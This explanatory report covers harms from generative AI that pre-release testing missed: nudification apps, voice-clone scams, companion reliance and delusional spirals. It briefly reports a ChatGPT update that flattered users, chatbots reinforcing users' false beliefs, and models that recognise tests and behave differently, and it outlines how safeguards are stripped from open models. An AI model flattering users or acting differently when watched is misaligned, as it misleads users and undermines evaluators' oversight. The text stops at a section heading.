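# Harms from deployed generative AI that pre-release testing did not anticipate

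## How are generative AI systems tested before release, and what can such tests miss?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from very large collections of existing examples. Pre-release testing includes all the checks developers run before the public can use this software, and it affects what companies release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several firms added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Some other harms became widely visible only after release, and four have drawn particular attention.

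Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Their targets are overwhelmingly women and girls, and schools have reported pupils using the apps on classmates.

Voice-clone scams use synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice from a recording. Criminals have used it to pose as company executives and family members and persuade victims to transfer money.

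Some people use companion chatbots as a friend, partner or confidant. Some of these users develop emotional reliance, an attachment to the chatbot that comes at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Evidence is mixed on how common this is and on whether the chatbots relieve loneliness or deepen it.

In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot build up a false belief over a long exchange. Journalists have described isolated cases of psychosis or suicide among chatbot users, though Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem.

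Each case raises the questions of why the checks before release missed the harm and how long it took to be recognized. Checks can miss a harm even when someone has predicted it. The recognition lag is the time from the release that made a harm possible to a stated point, such as the first press account, official count or dedicated test, and its length can vary considerably with the point chosen.

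### Models, derivative models and products

A generative model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns. In post-training, the developer refines the model's behaviour by first showing it good answers, written by people or other models, and then using a scoring system to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The criteria used in the score, and how heavily each one counts, shape how the finished model behaves.

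Most people only use models as part of a product, not in that bare state. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Companies can also build a product on another developer's model. Their app or website sends each user's request to the model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another) and displays the reply. People in the industry often call such a product a wrapper. A shop's customer-service chatbot may be a wrapper, even if it has its own name and manner.

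A derivative model is a deeper change, because somebody has trained or altered the model itself. Some developers sell this as a service. Others publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People have good reasons to alter them, such as adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect, but the same freedom lets a user train away the refusals that the developer put in, or delete the code that blocks harmful output. A test result applies to the version tested, and the model that reaches a particular person may be a different version inside a product unfamiliar to the testers.

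### What OpenAI checked in May 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through before release. The company published it on 2 May 2025, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter users. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts without involving real users. The prompts covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a stand-in for how useful people would find the model. Its own experts also talked to each candidate model in spot checks that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These experts knew the company's written rules for model behaviour and judged whether the answers felt right, hoping to notice problems that automated scores and user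 trials would miss.

Safety evaluations had more influence, since a bad result could stop a launch. OpenAI described these blocking tests as "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", though it also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It tested for deception and invented facts too, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

OpenAI ran two further checks, which it classes as safety tests, on its most advanced models. Frontier-risk tests measure whether a model could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave before release. OpenAI had both its own staff and outsiders red-team these models and new product features that looked risky.

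The last step was an A/B test, in which a small share of real users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use, all in aggregate. Ordinary users entered the process only at this stage, and none of the listed tests followed a person for a month and asked how they were.

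For big launches, the company publishes a system card, which describes the model's safety testing and known risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how broad this testing has become. It covers automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, conversations in which no single message reveals a user's harmful intent, and emotional reliance in users under 18. Many of its scores come from testing the model without the protective software used in ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to test the model itself, but it doesn't show how the model behaves inside any particular product.

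### How a threat model becomes a test

Most safety tests are based on a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, by what means and to whom. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, traces the practice to cybersecurity and national security, where analysis starts with an adversary.

Suppose the threat model is a person with a little laboratory training who wants to make a pathogen and asks a chatbot about methods. Testers can measure whether the chatbot is able to help. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that specialists had written up from their own work. It set the warning line at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the model scored 48.44%. Testers can also measure whether a model would help. They write the requests that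 such a person would send, including disguised ones, and calculate the percentage that the model refuses.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, links ability tests to red teaming. If a model scores below the threshold on ability, the developer can argue that misuse is implausible and safeguards are unnecessary. If it scores above the threshold, red teaming helps to establish whether the safeguards are good enough.

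This works well for weapons because the danger is visible in the request, the request comes from the wrongdoer, and a grader can judge the reply without knowing what happened to the person who received it. But somebody has to decide what belongs in the threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes that decision an explicit step, in which the developer chooses which weaknesses are in scope and which adversary intentions to consider. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and leaves a broader range of risks to the company's other procedures. Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. That is a reasonable way to direct scarce effort for mass-casualty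 weapons. Applied to fake nudes, it would let almost everything through, because a patient person with photo-editing software could already make them, even though generative AI made it easier.

### What this kind of test leaves out

Standard tests can be poor predictors of even the harms they target. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations across the industry cover too few uses, lean towards difficult or hostile prompts, and are sometimes recognisable to the model as tests, which changes its behaviour. The researchers checked whether OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts predicted which types of forbidden content would become more or less common after a new GPT-5 model was released. Among types whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the prompts predicted the direction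 correctly 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The researchers' own method, which has the new model answer a representative sample of real past conversations, was correct 92% of the time.

A better sample of conversations can improve a forecast, but it helps less with harms that nobody has thought to grade. Tests designed around malicious users are also poorly suited to cases where the user is the victim. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night, or tells it that he has found a hidden law of physics, makes no forbidden request, so a refusal test would not flag a warm, agreeable reply. To score that reply, the developer needs a rule for what counts as a bad answer and a set of prompts likely to produce one.

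OpenAI released the default ChatGPT model of 15 August 2025 before it had tests for emotional reliance or for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It introduced both tests in October and ran them on that model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the results as the share of replies that stay within OpenAI's rules. The August model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on delusion, psychosis and mania, compared with 0.874 on the older test for users who express an intent to harm themselves. An updated model of 3 October scored 0.976 and 0.926 on the new tests. OpenAI had built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low August scores. Those scores are therefore not error rates for ordinary use. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add both subjects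 to its standard safety testing for future models.

Generative AI can harm people who never use it, such as someone whose photograph is put through a nudification app or someone who answers a call from a cloned voice. Bengio and colleagues describe harm to such third parties as a market failure, because the victim bears the harm and the developer therefore has less reason to spend money on preventing it. A/B tests cannot correct for this, since only the people who requested the output rate it, and a customer who wanted a convincing fake will be satisfied with one. Refusal tests can address part of the problem when a request reveals its purpose, but many requests do not. For example, an instruction to read a sentence aloud in a certain voice looks the same whether or not the owner of the voice agreed.

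Tests can miss harm that builds up over weeks, partly because a grader often marks a single reply. Even the simulation by Williams and colleagues regenerates only the next answer in each conversation. They concede that this may miss the way a user and a model adapt to each other, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early trials. Those estimates measure how often a model misbehaves, not what happens to the user. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated audits without memory risk overlooking harms that emerge as a system adjusts to one person. This is more an argument than a measurement, but OpenAI's experience gives it some support. The company's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations among the places where its safeguards needed strengthening,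 and its *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* describes signs of risk that can be subtle and scattered across many messages.

Another company can give a tested model a new personality and market it to lonely people or to teenagers, and the developer's test scores do not carry over to that product. Even small changes may matter. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. A sample of the developer's own traffic may not cover these products either. The ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed excluded all API traffic and any conversation with an attached file. With an open-weight model, the developer may have no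 traffic to sample, because people run copies on their own machines, and later corrections may not reach those copies.

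## How did image models lead to apps that make fake nudes of real people?

People made fake nudes with AI before image generators made such pictures common. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history of the harm in December 2017, when users of the discussion site Reddit produced dozens of nude pictures of famous women with a face-swap model, which puts one person's face on another person's body. Only people with technical expertise could use the tools of that period, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nudes on the message board 4chan. Others could buy fakes from sellers, who charged an average of $87.50 for a video on one forum that has since closed, according to a study cited in *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025).

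DeepNude, an app that appeared in 2019, made a fake nude from a photograph of a clothed woman. Its developer had trained it only on images of women, and it could not produce nude images of men. Ding and colleagues report that it had more than 95,000 active users. The harm therefore existed in roughly its present form three years before Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

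Unlike DeepNude, which only made fake nudes, Stable Diffusion could draw almost anything. Stability AI published the model's weights, so other people could adapt it to a single purpose, such as making fake nudes.

### How filling in part of a picture can undress someone

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to millions of pictures and teaching it to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it little by little, guided by a written description.

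The same kind of model can replace part of an existing picture, which researchers call inpainting. The software keeps the rest of the photograph fixed, and the model fills the gap with something that fits the light, colours and shapes around it. People use inpainting to remove a stranger from a beach photograph or to restore a torn corner. The model cannot recover what was behind the stranger, so it generates a plausible piece of beach based on the many pictures of beaches in its training data.

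The model can replace the clothing in a photograph. The photograph doesn't show the body underneath, so the result is a guess based on pictures of other people. But the face, hair and room are still real, so friends and colleagues recognise the person.

A model can only make this guess well if it has learned what naked bodies look like. Developers trained general image models on huge collections of pictures copied from the web, and researchers have found pornography, intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material in some of them. Removing such pictures before training doesn't fully solve the problem. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that models can still produce child sexual abuse material afterwards.

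### From an open model to a paid website

Someone who wants to sell fake nudes can use an existing image model instead of training one from scratch. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London-based research organisation, describes nudification tools as typically built on open models such as Stable Diffusion. After removing the safeguards from a downloaded copy, an operator mostly has to build an ordinary online shop, with a page for uploading photographs and a way to take payment.

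Some operators don't run an image model themselves. They open their own nudification sites using API access bought from an existing one. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) found that five of the 20 sites it examined sold such access.

It is harder to establish how much of the trade is due to the open release. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, linked the growth of these services in 2023 to the arrival of several open diffusion models, whose pictures looked far more realistic than earlier fakes. Many of the sites in the Gibson study also said they were based on open-source models. But some sites claim to have sold AI-generated nudes since 2018, and DeepNude had shown that there was demand. The evidence fits an existing market that became much cheaper and easier to enter.

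### How large the trade has become

The first widely reported count came from Graphika in December 2023. *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reports that 24 million people visited the undressing websites of 34 providers in September, and that the number of links advertising such apps on social media, including X and Reddit, had risen by more than 2,400% since the start of that year. The percentage measures advertising, so the number of images may not have grown at the same rate.

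Gibson and colleagues looked more closely at what the sites sold. They found 24 sites by collecting names from campaign groups and "top nudifying apps" articles until no new ones appeared. Of these, 20 were still online in July 2024. Two researchers separately recorded what a customer would see on the first ten, and their records agreed closely. One of them then did the rest. The researchers uploaded no photographs, for ethical reasons, so the study describes what the sites advertised and not how well the tools worked.

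Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Nine offered to place the woman in a sexual act, and some could also change her weight or apparent age. Half mentioned in their terms of service that the user needed her consent, but none checked that she had given it.

Automation made fake nudes cheaper. On the 19 sites with automated tools, the cheapest paid plan averaged $0.31 an image and ranged from $0.06 to $1.00, though the researchers' companion article gives the average as $0.64. The twentieth site, where people made the images using AI tools, charged $20 an image. That is a fairer comparison for the automated price than the old forum price for a video.

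Seventeen sites accepted cryptocurrency, eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. Twelve let customers sign in with a Google account. Eight ran affiliate schemes, and those that published their terms paid promoters 25% to 50% of the revenue from customers they referred.

By March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had found 181 websites that turned uploaded photographs of real people into sexual images or videos. It found them through search engines and social media posts and checked each one by hand. Together the sites drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest drew more than 9 million. These figures are modelled estimates from a web-traffic company that had no data for 21 of the sites. They can't be compared with Graphika's 24 million to measure growth, because Graphika counted far fewer providers.

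About half of all visits to the ten largest sites were direct, and a quarter came from ordinary search results. Social media accounted for 5.8 million visits in three months, with YouTube and X the largest sources.

The 181 sites also have fewer than 181 owners. The researchers examined 28 of them in depth and found at least 12 groups of websites that appeared to share an operator, so an operator who loses one site can still use another. Some of these sites showed customers a familiar card-payment page but converted the money into cryptocurrency out of view, which made it harder for card companies to see what the payments were for.

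The true supply is probably larger, because the survey covered sites that could be found by searching and largely missed private groups. It also could not count images that people make on their own computers with downloaded models. 4chan users exchange advice on how to do this.

### The people in the photographs

Traffic figures are a poor guide to how many people these services have harmed, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did not try to estimate the number. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Murphy in 2023 that many victims never find out that a fake exists. A survey that asks people whether someone has made a fake nude of them will miss these cases.

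Ding and colleagues summarise research that links the images to psychological, physical, financial and reputational harm. They also describe a wider effect, in which women withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment. Gibson and colleagues draw partly on studies of people whose real intimate images were shared without consent. These victims said the abuse changed their sense of their own bodies. It is reasonable to expect similar effects from a convincing fake, although studies of real images cannot show that they are equally severe. Some of the damage does not depend on whether the picture is real. For example, an employer who searches for an applicant's name and finds a fake sex video may not invite her to an interview.

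The targets are often people the user knows. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysed 109,972 public posts from more than 30 platforms and found requests for fakes of girlfriends, former partners, sisters and cousins. One person asked for pictures of a teacher to endanger her job, and another planned to put a fake into a woman's group chat while she was in distress. The posts show that some users want the victim to see the picture, but not how common each motive is, because people who keep their fakes private are missing from the data.

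Galperin had already noticed high school and college students using the apps in 2023. Students face few obstacles, since a yearbook photograph or a social media post is enough and most sites do not check ages. Of the 163 sites accessible from the United Kingdom in April 2026, only two had measures to verify a visitor's age, 61 asked visitors to click a button to confirm that they were 18, and 100 did not ask. Adults in positions of trust have also used the apps on children. In November 2023, a North Carolina child psychiatrist received a 40-year prison sentence after using undressing apps on photographs of his patients.

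### Why testing the model did not catch it

Testers can check how often an image generator produces forbidden pictures while its safeguards are on. An open model could do well on this test and still be a good basis for a nudification site, because the site's operator uses a copy without the safeguards.

Testing whether a model could convincingly change the clothes in a photograph would not have revealed the risk either, because a tester would have recorded convincing results as a success. Fashion companies have good reasons to want this software, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue lists it among the tools that people misuse to make sexual images.

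A photograph does not show whether the person in it has consented, and the model receives the same file whether a woman uploads her own picture or her former boyfriend does. Gibson and colleagues argue that any legitimate service would have to verify who is in the picture and whether that person has agreed, perhaps by adapting the identity checks that some pornography platforms use. This check belongs in the product, so testing the model alone cannot assess it.

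Before release, a developer could have run a different test, checking what a stranger could do to someone else's photograph once the safeguards were removed. DeepNude was already an example of such misuse. But if the test had gone badly, the developer would have faced a difficult choice between changing what the model learned, with the limits already described, and keeping the weights private.

### Grok on X

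Even a developer that keeps control of its model can enable this harm if its own product undresses people in photographs on request. In late December 2025, xAI added picture editing to Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X. Users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women, and the edited pictures appeared publicly under the originals. Some users asked for a transparent bikini, and others for edits that were degrading but not nude.

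The largest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated from a sample. The group estimated that there were roughly 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 270,000 a day, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report. "Sexualised" includes images that are not nude.

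The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted requests instead, using a keyword search. It found more than 428,000 public posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. Some of these posts may have produced no image, and the search will have missed requests that used different words. The two figures measure different things and neither counts victims, but both put the number of attempts or images far above the "thousands" in Ding and colleagues' account.

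xAI limited access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing edits on 14 January. Grok then appeared to stop producing what people asked for, although the search still found more than 33,000 such requests in February and 15,000 in March. xAI could change the behaviour of every copy at once because the model ran on its own systems. Stability AI had no such option with the copies of Stable Diffusion on other people's computers. Stopping new edits did not remove the old ones, though, and researchers could still find sexualised Grok images from December on X in late March.

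None of the explanations for Stable Diffusion excuses this release. The harm had been well known for years, and users did not have to remove any safeguards or build a separate website. A tester could have typed the same requests that users later did, using an artificial photograph of a clothed person. Testing Grok's text answers would have been less useful. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six chatbots for a list of nudification apps, all six refused, including Grok, which called the apps highly unethical.

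X may also have had a legal duty to look for the problem first. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of a new feature before they launch it (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*). Authorities quickly opened investigations into X under that act and under EU data-protection law. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office began parallel investigations.

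### The new laws and their effect on supply

In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images that people report. This can limit the spread of a fake, but only after it has been made, posted and noticed. Almost 50 state laws add protections of varying strength. Several make it a crime to create AI-generated intimate images but don't clearly define the creator, who could be the user, the site's operator or the model's developer.

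In Britain, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to supply nudification tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images after a report. But the Online Safety Act does not require app stores to carry out the risk assessments it requires of social networks and search engines.

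The EU used to treat fake nudes mainly as a matter of illegal content, privacy and transparency (Euronews, 2026). Its new ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, targets the software. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the ban prohibits selling AI systems that are intended to make such images or that lack reasonable measures to prevent them. People and companies that use a system to make such images also break the law.

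The rule on safeguards could matter most for general image generators. The law firm Taylor Wessing, which 444 quotes, expects the ban to cover a general generator that lacks proper safeguards if users can predictably get such images from it without substantial technical changes. That would describe Grok in early January much better than a downloaded model that someone has altered. The rule also gives developers a reason to test for this harm before they release a product in the EU.

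*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reports that the ban protects only identifiable people and allows sexual images of adults who have explicitly agreed. An official at Luxembourg's data-protection authority told Soares that the ban was "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on a system's purpose and use. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The European Commission is still consulting on its guidelines, with comments open until 8 January 2027.

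On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most visited nudification sites in the EU were still online, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator. *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Die Grünen politicians who campaigned for the ban, reports that the ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The researchers tested the sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph to avoid using a real person's picture. No site rejected it, and five produced a nude image for free.

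It is too early to judge the law after one day, but enforcement started slowly. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the authorities meant to supervise the AI rules, and that eleven other countries had only temporary arrangements. The Commission did send questions that day to Apple, Google and Meta about nudification apps on their services.

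Pressure on such companies has had some visible effect. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally remove women's clothes, with 705 million downloads between them. The stores deleted most of these, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found numerous nudification apps when it searched in March. The same searches found none in June, though they would miss an app that can remove clothes but calls itself a photo editor.

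## How do voice-clone and deepfake video scams work, and how much do they cost?

In a voice-clone scam, a criminal uses a recording of a real person to copy their voice. The scam usually has two victims, because the person whose voice is copied is rarely the person who pays. The same is true of scams that use deepfake video, which makes a real person appear to say or do something they never did.

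### From a short recording to a usable voice

Older software could also imitate a particular speaker, but generally needed hours of that person's speech. Newer systems need far less because their developers have trained them on recordings of thousands of other people. From these recordings, a model learns how voices differ and what speakers have in common, such as how written words become sounds and where people pause.

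Voice-cloning software reduces a short recording to a set of numbers that represent features such as pitch, tone and accent. The user then types a sentence, and the model generates speech that fits both the words and the numbers. The recording does not need to contain those words, because the model fills the gaps with patterns learned from other speakers.

In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Speechify, a commercial product, accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks US authorities to act against the company. A voicemail greeting or social media video can be long enough.

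Typing text for a cloned voice to read is too slow for natural conversation, so on a live call a criminal can use voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another person's voice as they talk. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) quotes an FBI agent on romance scams in which criminals offer to talk by phone and use AI to disguise their voice or appearance. Some video fakes change the mouth in existing footage to match a new soundtrack, and others use face-swap models.

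### How criminals use the copies

In a distress scam, the victim hears what sounds like a relative saying they have been in an accident or arrested. Somebody then asks for bail or a ransom, usually in cash, wire transfers or gift cards, according to BGR's *AI Voice Cloning Apps Should Terrify You*. The caller often begs the victim not to tell the rest of the family, since one call to the real relative would end the scam. Criminals ran this fraud for years without AI by relying on poor phone connections and frightened grandparents, but a cloned voice makes the first few seconds of the call more convincing.

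Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 about a call in which she heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man demanded $1 million, then lowered his demand to $50,000. Before paying anything, she learned that her daughter was safe. The evidence that the voice was cloned is her own certainty that she recognised it as her daughter's.

Frauds against companies rely on authority more than fear. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that the head of a British energy firm had taken a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller, who had the boss's slight accent, wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive sent it. He became suspicious only when the criminals asked for a second payment. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, blamed AI software, though a talented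 human mimic could have made the call.

The fraud against the engineering company Arup in January 2024 used video as well. An employee in Hong Kong received a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a trick but was reassured by a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee then made 15 transfers, which BGR says totaled $25 million. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from existing footage, in which case the fake colleagues did not have to answer questions.

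The third kind of fraud starts with an advertisement. In July 2023, the British consumer journalist Martin Lewis warned about a Facebook video that used a copy of his face and voice to promote an investment scheme called "Quantum AI". He had built his reputation on careful financial advice and did not appear in advertisements. The scam relied on viewers' trust in him, so the criminals did not need to know anything about a viewer's family or employer.

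The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes what typically follows in an investment scam. The victim joins a chat group with supposed experts, sends money to a fake trading platform and watches invented profits grow. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees. The faked celebrity may appear only at the start, and much of the loss comes weeks later, after long conversations with people or chatbots.

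Advertising platforms earn money from some of these campaigns. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that Meta, which owns Facebook, earned over $49 million in seven years from more than 150,000 political scam advertisements involving deepfakes and other misleading content. The federation is not neutral, because it is suing Meta over scam advertising, but the finding comes from the newspaper.

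### Whether listeners can tell

In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people, who identified the synthetic clips 73% of the time. Hearing examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly. The researchers used an ordinary speech generator and did not try to imitate anyone the listeners knew.

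A later paper, *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), tested clones of particular people. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised the AI voices about 60% of the time. The 80% figure probably matters more to a scammer, because someone who answers the phone asks who is calling before wondering whether the caller is human.

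In *Voice Clones Sound Realistic But Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, Lavan and colleagues (2025) tested 80 voices, half of them synthetic. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. The small gap shows that the clones were convincing and that people who expect fakes start to doubt real voices.

All these listeners were in an experiment and knew that some voices might be fake. A mother who gets a scam call has heard her son speak all his life, which should help her recognize a clone. But she has no reason to suspect one, and the voice may be crying over a poor phone line. It's hard to say whether her familiarity with his voice outweighs these disadvantages.

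### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime from the public, first counted complaints involving AI separately in its 2025 figures. Of roughly one million complaints, 22,364 involved AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. People aged 60 or over filed 14% of the AI complaints but reported 39% of the AI-related losses, about $352 million.

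The FBI also divided the AI complaints by type of crime. The final column compares the AI losses with all reported losses from the same crime.

| Type of crime | AI complaints | AI losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
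| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |

Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses. Business email compromise includes false payment instructions that appear to come from an executive, by email, phone or video call. Few AI-related complaints involved it, but their average loss was about $224,000.

Distress calls, the best-known form of voice-clone scam, fall under confidence and romance fraud. The FBI puts losses from these calls at a little over $5 million, or about 0.6% of reported AI-related losses, and some of the calls may not have involved a clone. One reason the share is so small is that a caller who claims to need bail within the hour can usually get only what a family has at hand, while an investment scam can continue until the victim's savings are gone. The average AI-related investment complaint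 involved about $145,000.

These figures don't isolate cloned voices or faked video. The $632 million includes schemes in which scammers may have used AI only to write chat messages. The listed crime types add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves almost 8,900 complaints and $95 million without a type.

### Why the true figure could be higher or lower

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information in it refers to AI. Victims who never suspect a clone won't mention one, so the FBI's count is more likely to miss convincing fakes than obvious ones.

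AI-related investment losses were $632 million, out of more than $8 billion in all investment losses. The FBI concludes from this gap that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers were still using human callers and stolen photographs.

The label can also cover scams that didn't use AI. Victims may blame AI for a voice that a person imitated or a message that a person wrote. Some schemes also use the term "AI" as a sales pitch. A victim of "Quantum AI" would probably mention the name in a complaint, which could then count as AI-related even if the victim had never seen a deepfake. FBI analysts review complaints where appropriate, but they have little way to tell whether a voice was cloned if nobody recorded the call.

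Other official figures don't show how much voice-clone and deepfake scams cost. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, recorded $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 figure, as the Consumer Federation of America notes in its complaint. This total covers every kind of impersonation, including callers who simply claim to be from the tax office. The increase coincided with the arrival of cheap voice clones, but also with other changes, such as the growth of scams on social media.

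### How $893 million becomes $6.3 billion

The most widely quoted higher estimate comes from *The Scam Economy* (2026) by the Consumer Federation of America, an association of US consumer groups. The federation used a 2017 government survey of 51,200 adults, in which only 14% of fraud victims had reported the crime to the authorities. Assuming that only about one loss in seven is reported, it multiplies reported losses by 7.1 to estimate the true total.

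In its July 2026 update, the Consumer Federation of America applied this multiplier to the new FBI figures. This raised the estimate of total losses from online crime from $20.9 billion to $148.2 billion, and of AI losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion. The $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion, because the FBI applies the AI label to crimes already counted in the total, although the federation's press release describes the AI figure as an addition.

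The calculation assumes that the share of lost money reported by victims is the same as the share of incidents they report. A person who has lost a house deposit is probably more likely to call the police than one who has lost $50. If so, the multiplier is too high. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people may report large losses more often but defends the assumption as reasonable.

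It also treats a 14% reporting rate as a cautious choice, because several other studies found lower rates. But it cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam or attack said they had contacted law enforcement. At that rate, the $893 million in reported losses would mean an estimated total loss of about $3.4 billion. At the lowest rates the federation mentions, 4% to 5%, the total would be around $20 billion. None of these studies measured how often victims of AI fraud report it.

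Multiplying the FBI's figure to account for people who never complained also multiplies its labelling errors. The method can't correct for victims who complained without knowing that the voice was fake, or remove those who wrongly blamed AI. The $6.3 billion is best read as an illustration of how much underreporting could matter, and is an even less reliable measure of losses to voice cloning or deepfakes than the FBI's figure.

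### Why testing the speech did not catch the scam

Developers of speech software commonly measure how natural the output sounds and how closely it resembles the speaker. A voice clone that could deceive a close relative of the speaker would score very well on both measures.

Speechify also didn't block scripts from known scams when the Consumer Federation of America tested it for its complaint. Both its ready-made and cloned voices read every script. In one, a boss stuck in a confidential meeting asks an employee to buy five $100 gift cards. In another, a frightened grandchild needs $5,000 for bail.

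A grader who saw only the grandchild's script would have little reason to reject it, since a novelist could have written the scene for an audiobook, and a bank might want the same recording to train its staff. The speech becomes part of a crime when somebody plays it to a grandmother and tells her where to send the money. The company that generated the audio normally sees neither the call nor the payment. A filter could stop the most familiar scripts, but a scammer could reword them or use an innocent opening line and have a human accomplice ask for the money.

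Developers can still test whether their product lets someone clone a voice without the speaker's permission, even if they can't predict every scam. OpenAI was more cautious in 2024, when it withheld its voice-cloning model from general release.

### What happened when outsiders tested for consent

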